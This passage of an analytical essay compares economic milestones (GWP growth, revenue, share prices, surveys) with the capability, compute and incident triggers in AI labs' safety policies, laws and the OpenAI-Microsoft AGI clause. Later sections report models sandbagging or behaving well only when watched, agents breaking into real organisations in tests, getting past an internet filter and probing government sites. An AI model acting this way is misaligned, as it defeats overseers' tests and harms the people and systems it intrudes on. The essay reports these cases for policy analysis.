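Total output at that moment is $(k-1)/(k-2)$, up from barely above 1 four years earlier. If AI's output multiplies by 2.5 each year, total output has almost tripled over those four years, which passes the test for a slow takeoff. If AI's output triples each year, total output has not quite doubled, and if AI's output quadruples, total output has risen by only about half. AI's output grows at a constant rate in every case, so the test measures how fast AI's share of the economy grows as much as how smoothly AI improves.

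Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the test for another reason. He expects growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, so the first one-year doubling would never happen.

### From a fifth of the work to all of it

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how much time would pass between AI that matters a great deal to the economy and AI that can do everything. He considered measuring the time it takes economic growth to rise from 5 to 30 per cent a year, but decided against it because AI could improve explosively while bottlenecks kept growth low.

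Instead he measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritized them. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the tasks.

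The starting point of 20 per cent is somewhat arbitrary. Davidson thought 5 per cent was too low, because a single success such as self-driving vehicles might be enough to reach it, and 50 per cent too high, because AI might already be transforming the world by then. World output was about 100 trillion dollars a year and workers received roughly half of it, so 20 per cent of their work is worth about 10 trillion dollars a year.

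He estimated the interval from how much more effective computing the more capable AI would need for training and how fast effective computing grows. This measure counts better algorithms as well as more chips. His best guess was that training would require 10,000 times as much, which would take eight years to reach if effective computing grew about threefold a year. Allowing for AI's own contribution to research and for uncertainty about the inputs reduced the median to about three years. His personal estimate was also three years, with a 10 per cent chance of less than about four months and a 10 per cent chance of more than 20 years.

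Davidson says his model can't directly predict when AI will become superhuman at deception or able to kill everyone. But he thinks AI that could replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity permanently. The date his model gives for full replacement is therefore roughly the latest date for that risk threshold, though the danger could come much earlier. If AI became dangerous between being able to do a fifth of the work and all of it, and that interval lasted three years, the economic milestones would date the risk threshold to within three years. They would be much less useful if AI became dangerous before it could do a fifth of the work.

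### How much the wording matters

Estimates of the share of tasks AI can automate depend heavily on what counts as automating a task. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks could feasibly be automated at the time. The median answer was 21.5 per cent, slightly above Davidson's starting point. A few years later, Davidson put the share that AI could readily automate below 1 per cent because the market for AI was so small. The estimates probably differ in large part because "feasibly" is a much weaker condition than "readily". Davidson also counts only cognitive tasks and weights them by value.

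The table gives the year by which survey respondents thought each kind of automation had a 50% chance of happening. Most of the figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which compares three surveys in the same series. The 2016 figure for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the 2018 figures are from Gruetzemacher and colleagues.

| Year of survey | What machines could do | Even odds by |
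|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2016 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2138 |
| 2018 | 90% of tasks that people are paid to do | 2043 |
| 2018 | 99% of tasks that people are paid to do | 2068 |
| 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2164 |
| 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
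| 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is hard to justify logically, but it appeared in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in one sample. The researchers suggest several possible causes besides a confusion between feasibility and adoption. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, respondents also had to consider four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and name another that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's manual skill may make full automation seem much further off.

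Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, the researchers asked half of the respondents for the year by which the automation of every task would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. The published forecast of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

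Changes between surveys are easier to interpret than the dates, because the questions stayed almost the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for occupations moved 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey was still the most recent large one when Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026. By then, prediction markets and models based on computing gave central estimates in the 2030s. Some Metaculus forecasts had dropped from about 50 years away to about five, even for definitions of AGI that include robotics. Those definitions differ from the survey's, so wording also explains part of the gap between the 2030s and 2047.

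Better wording wouldn't remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

### Milestones closer to the cause

Some forecasters have moved to milestones that would come before fast economic growth and help cause it. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Most Important Century*, focuses on AI that automates scientific and technological advancement. Such AI could greatly speed up growth, but it could also design new weapons or better AI before most firms had changed how they work.

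The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, uses an even narrower milestone, the automated coder. This is an AI that could do all the coding at a leading AI company. The milestone is still defined by work, specifically the work that speeds up AI research. Its main disadvantage is that outsiders can't check whether it has been reached, because the evidence is inside the company.

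Kokotajlo's point of no return is the most relevant milestone for someone trying to prevent a catastrophe, and the hardest to assign a date to. He expects people to lose their influence gradually, so it may not happen on a particular day, and historians might later disagree about when it did. A reader of his essay suggested looking for the period in which existential risk rises fastest. That avoids having to choose a single day, but the probability of an existential catastrophe can't be observed either.

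Kokotajlo wants to judge takeoff speed by five questions about the period before the point of no return, rather than by economic growth. He asks whether smaller failures will alert people, whether AI systems will differ from one another, whether people will understand the risk, whether power will be spread among many groups, and whether the world will already have become very strange. He gives an example in which the two approaches lead to different conclusions. New AI takes years to spread through the economy, so growth stays low until after the point of no return. But by then everyone has had years to see what is coming, so the takeoff is slow in the sense that matters to him, but fast by Christiano's test.

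### Revenue and share prices

Forecasters who reject GWP can still use other economic evidence. The AI Futures Project has extrapolated AI companies' revenue to the point where it makes up most of the world economy, which gives a date in the early 2030s. It gives this method some weight, but trusts it less than its own model. Revenue is harder to game than a benchmark because customers have to pay, and it starts to rise long before total output does.

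The time needed to reach a revenue milestone depends heavily on the growth rate. If AI companies earned 100 billion dollars a year and world output stayed at about 115 trillion, their revenue would have to grow about 575-fold to equal half of world output. This would take just under six years if revenue tripled annually, and just over nine if it doubled. Few industries keep up either rate for that long. Revenue figures would also exclude a model that its developer used only for research.

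Share prices might give earlier warning, because investors think ahead. Kokotajlo accepts that they are a better measure than GWP but doesn't think they are a great one, because some of his objections to GWP also apply to them.

A high share price can also be hard to interpret. *Finance and AI Timelines*, written when the chip designer Nvidia was worth 2.5 trillion dollars, argued that investors expected AI to be no more transformative than the search engine. Nvidia designs chips but other companies manufacture them, so AI that could design chips would make Nvidia worthless. On this reading, Nvidia's high price was evidence *against* AGI. That seems too strong, because a price averages over many possible futures, and in some of them Nvidia might earn enormous profits before AI replaced its engineers.

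Share prices are even less informative about catastrophe. Suppose an AI company would be worth 1 trillion dollars if AI were an ordinary technology, 20 trillion if it safely transformed the economy, and nothing after a catastrophe. If the probabilities of these outcomes are 80, 10 and 10 per cent, the company's expected value is 2.8 trillion. It would be the same with no chance of catastrophe and about a 9.5 per cent chance of safe transformation, so an investor couldn't use the share price to tell the two situations apart.

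### Is a precise proxy better than a vague target?

Whether Kokotajlo is right to prefer a vague but relevant definition depends on how closely the economic milestone and the danger are connected. Let $s_E$ be the typical error, in years, of a forecast of the economic milestone, and $s_G$ the typical error in estimating the gap between that milestone and the danger. Let $s_R$ be the error of forecasting the danger directly. If the first two errors are independent, the economic milestone gives the better estimate of when AI becomes dangerous only if

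$$s_E^2 + s_G^2 < s_R^2.$$

Suppose forecasts of the economic milestone are off by about four years ($s_E$) and direct forecasts of the danger by about eight. If forecasters know the gap between the two to within about six years ($s_G$), estimating the danger from the milestone gives an error of 7.2 years, slightly better than the direct forecast. If the gap is uncertain by eight years, the error is 8.9 years, which is worse than the direct forecast. A precise definition of the milestone can reduce $s_E$ but not $s_G$. Christiano expects growth to speed up before the point of no return and Kokotajlo probably expects the reverse, so their dispute about definitions is largely a dispute about $s_G$.

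GWP is also less precise than it looks. Christiano and Kokotajlo argued about whether someone alive in 1700 could have noticed that growth was speeding up. Christiano pointed to Britain, where the population had grown by 0.39 per cent a year since 1500, compared with 0.14 per cent over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo had estimates of world output that showed growth of 0.40 per cent a year around 1700. But the same estimates showed 0.47 per cent around 1350, which he put down to recovery from disasters, so a careful observer might have dismissed the later rise as noise. They were looking at the past, with centuries of hindsight, and still disagreed about what the numbers showed. (Kokotajlo came away thinking that the history supported his view less than he had believed.)

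Christiano offered a modern equivalent, in which American output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven. An observer might not be sure that growth had entered a new phase until the end of the seven-year doubling, when the world would already be very strange. Publishing growth figures every quarter wouldn't fix this, because it takes years of data to distinguish a new trend from a boom.

The way statisticians adjust for prices can also hide large differences in technology. Suppose people spend half of their income on goods that AI can make cheaper and half on things it can't. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, a basket that used to cost 100 dollars costs 55. If it makes them 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over 50. With inflation measured by that basket, the same income buys 1.8 times as much in the first case and twice as much in the second, although the technology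 in the second is a thousand times better.

Laws could also keep AI's abilities from showing up in growth figures. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* considers a world in which governments keep AI out of housing and medicine. Very strong AI tools could then exist without making most people richer. A commenter on the essay replies that many measures other than output could track AI's effects, and asks which ones would have shown computers replacing typists. The number of typists would have been as concrete a measure as GWP and much more closely tied to that change.

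Vague milestones also have a serious drawback, because nobody can learn from forecasts that use them. If two people both predict a point of no return in 2032, they may mean different things, and in 2033 they may not agree on who was right. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field already lacks settled forecasts for checking anyone's record. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore a good reason to avoid GWP, but it doesn't justify using a vague milestone instead. The automated coder is a reasonable compromise, since an AI company could check whether it still needed its programmers, and the answer would be directly relevant to how quickly more dangerous systems might follow.

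### Do people who expect rapid growth also expect catastrophe?

Forecasters have published different views on the relationship between fast economic growth and catastrophe. Yudkowsky expects catastrophe without fast growth. Kokotajlo thinks most of the risk comes from scenarios in which the point of no return arrives before growth speeds up. If forecasters thought fast growth and catastrophe usually came together, that would be some support for using one to predict the other.

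Davidson put only about a 15 per cent chance on AI becoming able to disempower humanity while it was still adding less than 3 trillion dollars a year to the economy. This suggests that he expects a sizeable economic effect first, but 3 trillion dollars was only about 3 per cent of world output. AI could come to add that much a year over several years while growth stayed far below 30 per cent. A low economic milestone could therefore be reached before AI became that dangerous, even if the usual definition of transformative AI was met only afterwards.

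One reader of Kokotajlo's essay thought at least one kind of harm from AI was much more likely than fast growth. For the following ten years, he put about 80 per cent on AI persuasion becoming a serious problem, for example by influencing major political outcomes, and about 20 per cent on language models raising annual growth above 20 per cent. He also put about 20 per cent on extreme risks from AI agents that seek power, mainly by hacking.

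The separate probabilities of two events don't show how likely both are to happen. If each has a 20 per cent chance, the chance of both could be anywhere from zero to 20 per cent. The 2023 survey has the same limitation. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of advanced AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. The group's combined forecast for full automation of labour didn't reach 50 per cent until 2116. Many respondents evidently took the risk seriously without expecting full automation soon, but these group figures don't show how each person's two answers were related.

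Even a strong correlation between individuals' forecasts of fast growth and catastrophe could be misleading, because both forecasts depend on how likely each person thinks powerful AI is. Suppose one person gives powerful AI an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century and another gives it 20 per cent. Both think that, if it arrives, fast growth and catastrophe each have a 30 per cent chance, independently of the other. The first person's forecast is 24 per cent for each outcome and the second's is 6 per cent. The person who gives fast growth a higher chance also gives catastrophe a higher chance, but neither thinks that fast growth would make catastrophe more likely once powerful AI exists.

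Forecasters could avoid this problem by giving two conditional estimates of the chance of catastrophe, one for the ten years after growth first passes 9 per cent and one for ten years without such growth. They would need to specify the order of events in the question, because a catastrophe can prevent growth from speeding up. A forecaster who only compared futures with and without fast growth might therefore conclude that growth makes people safer.

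## Which triggers do safety frameworks and laws use?

A milestone that triggers a safeguard has to be more precise than one used in a forecast, because someone must decide whether the safeguard applies to a model before it goes on sale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tied most of their safeguards to particular dangerous abilities. Lawmakers have mostly started with figures that are easier to check, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. Neither group has made its requirements depend on AGI or faster economic growth.

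### How a capability trigger works

OpenAI sets a trigger by describing how a model could contribute to severe harm and defining a measurable threshold for the ability involved. It promises not to deploy a model past that threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Models at the High level need those safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development, since they might do harm before anyone outside the company can use them.

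According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, the framework requires different safeguards for different abilities. High capability in biology requires tighter security and, if outsiders can use the model, protection against misuse. High capability in cyber requires both of these and probably also protection against the model's own misbehaviour when OpenAI uses it widely in-house. High capability in AI self-improvement requires only the tighter security. OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level.

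Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets an alert below each dangerous capability level. The company prepares a response when a model reaches the alert, so that it has some time before the model becomes dangerous.

Anthropic once put a number on this margin. Its tests had to leave room for a sixfold increase in effective computing. If effective computing grows ninefold a year, a sixfold margin lasts

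$$12 \times \frac{\ln 6}{\ln 9} \approx 9.8\ \text{months}.$$

If AI research ran twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and the same margin would last less than five months. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature for anyone to know how large the margin should be.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns the automation of research. The fourth covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and it depends partly on how much access people have given the system. None of the four is about cyberattacks, so Anthropic had no formal trigger for one of its most costly safety decisions, which was to withhold Mythos Preview from the public because of its cyber skill.

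### Why the companies chose abilities

Google DeepMind starts from a severe harm and works out the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in it. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Mass unemployment would be severe, but it fits the last condition poorly because it would probably take years and governments could compensate for some of it. Gradual disempowerment might fit better, because people could lose their influence permanently, but nobody knows how to measure that risk by testing a model.

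Anthropic also had a political reason. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the company hoped each threshold would produce evidence it could take to other companies and governments. Evidence that a model can help make a biological weapon supports a specific demand, such as better screening of requests. If a company instead announced that its model was generally intelligent, officials would have to work out what to protect against.

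Practicality also affects which abilities the companies test. Anthropic's research threshold covers energy, robotics and weapons development in principle, but for now the company measures only AI research, because it expects models to be strongest there and finds progress easier to assess.

The companies have also dropped some abilities as triggers. In 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint" that led to more testing instead of automatic safeguards. It had adopted the threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned more about the threats. OpenAI lists replication among the abilities it is still researching.

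### What is left of the duty to pause

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

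The February 2026 revision removed that unconditional commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) calls the revision the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now promises only what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, and it separates those plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It couldn't tell whether some models had passed a threshold, which weakened its case for joint action, and American politics had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require government help.

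Its main argument is that if one developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do research on the strongest models. This could be right, depending on how much the pause changes the others' behaviour. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is about 9.6 per cent. If one stops and the others don't change, the total falls to 7.8 per cent. The pause makes the world less safe only if the risk from each of the other four rises by about a quarter, to 2.5 per cent or more. That might happen if the developer that paused had been doing unusually good safety research and sharing it, but not if its research had little effect on its rivals.

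Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the research-automation threshold. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures, which Anthropic then has to match. Neither duty applies if a rival is close behind and careless, though that may well be the most dangerous case. A model that crossed only a weapons threshold wouldn't trigger either duty.

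Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. But because it promises only to consider a pause, outsiders have no date on which they can check whether it kept that promise.

### What brings a developer under the law

The laws combine a rule about who is covered with a list of events that require action.

| Law | Who it covers | What then sets off a duty |
|---|---|---|
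| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above $10^{25}$ training operations | Reaching that figure, or learning that a model will: notify the European Commission within two weeks. Developers must also test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers training models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Releasing a new model: publish a report. A critical safety incident: report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
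| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, with similar computing and revenue limits after amendment | A safety incident: report it within 72 hours |

The tenfold difference between the computing thresholds matters. A common approximation for the computing used in training is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is enough for the European threshold but not the Californian one.

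A model above the European figure is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In doing so, the Commission can consider how widely businesses use the model, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This user count is the closest any of the three laws comes to an economic threshold, but it measures adoption, so a popular translation tool could reach it without being able to do most jobs.

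California's law lets developers set their own capability thresholds and doesn't specify a capability at which every company must add a particular safeguard. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and it is legally bound to follow that framework. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

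This gives a company a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the document it files. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, partly because its own policy uses "catastrophic risk" for much larger harms than the law does, such as threats to human existence. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by the blogger thezvi.

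Laws also use money to define harm and set penalties. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as expert-level help with a weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The European Act allows fines for these developers of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

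None of these sums measures whether AI can do people's jobs. A start-up with $50 million in revenue might build a model that outperforms humans at most work and still avoid California's heavier duties, while a large advertising company would face them after training a mediocre model with enough computing power. The revenue limit sensibly spares small firms the paperwork, but it leaves a gap in the law for small firms with dangerous models.

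Federal legislation could change these triggers in the United States. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that includes risk assessments, audits, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A speed limit would make the pace of AI research a legal trigger. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden a significant amount of state law.

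### Computing, abilities or estimated risk

Training compute is a useful trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a regulator can check it without judging how capable the model is. But it is an increasingly poor measure of danger. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, an ability that needs $10^{26}$ operations today will need less than $10^{25}$ in a little over two years, and a model with that ability could fall below both compute thresholds. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer attention, but not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

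Capability tests are more direct, but they don't measure how many people would misuse the capability or how well the safeguards work. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers limits on the estimated risk itself. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The paper describes such a limit as more principled than a capability threshold, because it concerns the harm people want to avoid, but harder to evaluate reliably.

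Invented numbers can illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a company will accept an added risk of one in a thousand per year that somebody uses its model to start a pandemic. It thinks that between one and 20 groups a year will try, and that the model adds between 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points to each group's chance of success. The added risk is then between one in 10,000 and one in 50. That range runs from a tenth of the limit to 20 times the limit, so two honest analysts could reach opposite decisions.

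Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable, and that risk estimates could play a larger part if they become more reliable.

Anthropic's Risk Reports have moved some way in that direction by weighing abilities and safeguards together and describing the overall risk in words such as "low". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for research automation. A company that acted on capability might therefore have had to strengthen its safeguards, while one that acted only on estimated risk could have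 carried on as before.

### When a test can't settle the question

A capability trigger needs a test that some models fail. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Longer studies, such as the laboratory trial of novices, finish too late to settle the question for the newest models.

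Tests of AI research have the same problem. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests have saturated, with models scoring too near the top to be told apart. In February, Anthropic warned that ruling out that its models had met its research threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like. In August it judged that they hadn't met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE reports that it was less confident than before.

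On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling in the pace of progress that it expects but hasn't yet observed.

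Acting on a forecast is sensible when measurements arrive late. In the October version of its filings, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

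Even an evaluator with unusual access can tell the public only so much. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared private data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speedup would help other companies go faster. This is a real drawback of openness, though it also gives a company a convenient reason to keep its commercial secrets.

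Like CB-2, the research threshold changed as Anthropic's models approached it. The company revised it in July 2026, four months before declaring it met. Under the July wording, AI's contribution counts only if overall progress accelerates. If progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI, and AI tools keep it at the usual pace, AI has doubled the speed of research, but this doesn't count. Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of rapid self-improvement, and that a steady pace might simply continue. The distinction is fair, but the change removed one way of crossing the threshold. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the August report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, when the threshold was two. With numbers that close, small choices about definitions can decide whether a duty applies.

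A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging, the company may conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If it behaves well only under observation, the company may relax safeguards that are still needed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and OpenAI is still researching how to test for sandbagging. Repeating the same test won't reveal the problem if the model recognises the test each time.

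Even when a trigger works as intended, the safeguard it sets off may fail and leave people exposed. In August, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests. It then raised its retrospective estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

### What prompted the pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed its work in the summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and the possibility that Astra was at the Critical level for cyber. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI paused its strongest models in research environments where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models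 intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

The capability trigger led OpenAI to monitor all uses of Astra that involved tools and to keep many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security rules. Monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. But the first pause came before 7 August, when OpenAI made its judgment about Astra, so the attack must have prompted at least some of the action. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting its framework as its models approached the Critical thresholds, most of which it had drafted in 2023.

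Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had paused external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, training in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

OpenAI paused again in September, stopping most training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had got past an internet filter during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to something its agents had already done.

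Incidents are persuasive because they show that the model is capable of the behaviour. Their drawback as triggers is that the first clear incident might be the catastrophe. The companies were fortunate that these incidents did limited damage.

Anthropic's announcement in November was closer to the intended use of capability triggers, because the company acted on a forecast before the expected models existed. The policy then calls for detailed records of AI development, ambitious security research and more thorough tests of the models' behaviour. It doesn't require a pause if competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications, and Amodei wrote the same month that pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable".

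## For which decisions does an economic trigger work?

AI can gain dangerous capabilities before it has much effect on the economy, so companies and lawmakers have good reason to avoid basing most safety triggers on economic figures. But some decisions about AI concern money or jobs, and an economic trigger may suit those. OpenAI and Microsoft tried for almost seven years to base one such decision on AGI, changing the test several times before dropping it.

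### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces what happened to this condition.

| Version | Test for AGI | Who decided | What AGI would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | The Charter's definition | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Microsoft's licences would not have covered AGI |
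| 2023 agreement, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in total profit | OpenAI | As above |
| October 2025 | Not public | OpenAI, with an expert panel to verify | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and some of Microsoft's rights would have ended |
| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

The clause was originally a safety measure to keep Microsoft from misusing AGI, according to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*. But the Charter's definition of AGI is vague, and OpenAI, one of the two parties, had the power to apply it. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's six board members would decide when the company had attained AGI.

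An early declaration would have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely on the strength of one impressive model (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*). According to Futurism, Altman reportedly believed that OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella was sceptical. Each chief executive's view suited his company. Both may have been sincere, but the Charter included no way to settle the matter.

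The 2023 agreement used a numerical profit test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profit to which its earliest investors were entitled. In 2019, OpenAI had capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its nonprofit. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents in which Microsoft aimed for a return of $92 billion on its early investments. The test therefore roughly marked when OpenAI could pay its investors everything it owed them.

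Even the profit threshold could be read in two ways. The wording that Willison quotes refers to systems with "the ability to generate" the profit, whereas heise online describes a model that actually generates it. Under the first reading, OpenAI might have been able to use a sales forecast to argue that it had met the threshold. Under the second, AGI was probably many years away, since OpenAI expected to lose about 5 billion dollars in 2024.

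A profit test is a sensible way to decide when investors have earned enough, but it does not measure danger. A company that made $10 billion a year for ten years from a harmless chatbot with advertisements would have reached AGI by this test. A model that could help someone start a pandemic would earn nothing if its developer kept it off the market. Competition could also keep profits near zero while every company's models became more dangerous.

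In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This made a self-serving declaration harder, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition of AGI it would use.

By then little of the safety purpose remained. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, with unspecified "appropriate safety guardrails". The panel's verdict would mainly have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to OpenAI's research methods, and its share of OpenAI's revenue, which was reportedly about 20 per cent. If OpenAI had revenue of 40 billion dollars a year, ending that share would have saved it about 8 billion a year.

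In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They then removed its effect. Under new terms announced on 27 April, OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI before working out its obligations (Quartz, 2026). Brockman's "AGI era" announcement that September therefore had no effect on the payments.

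A date and a cap are better triggers than AGI for dividing revenue, because both companies can check them. The clause's history also suggests that parties who can renegotiate a trigger may do so just as it becomes inconvenient.

### How to judge a trigger

A good trigger is relevant to the harm, goes off early enough for people to prevent it, and is observable to those who have to act. Nobody with an interest in the outcome can easily set it off or hold it back. As a safety trigger, the $100 billion test was reasonably observable but irrelevant to the harm. The board's judgment could have taken danger into account, but OpenAI controlled it.

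The right sensitivity depends on the cost of mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the harm is coming, given that the trigger has gone off. Let $F$ be the cost of acting needlessly, and $M$ the net loss from failing to act when the harm is coming. If acting prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when $pM > (1-p)F$, or

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

Suppose delaying a model costs 1 billion dollars and failing to delay a dangerous one costs 1 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is at least 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that extra support for the unemployed would waste 10 billion dollars if nobody needed it, and that withholding it would cost 30 billion if people did. The government should then wait until the probability that people need it reaches 25 per cent. A safety trigger can therefore be worth having even if nearly all its alarms are false, but a trigger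 for unemployment support should be more selective.

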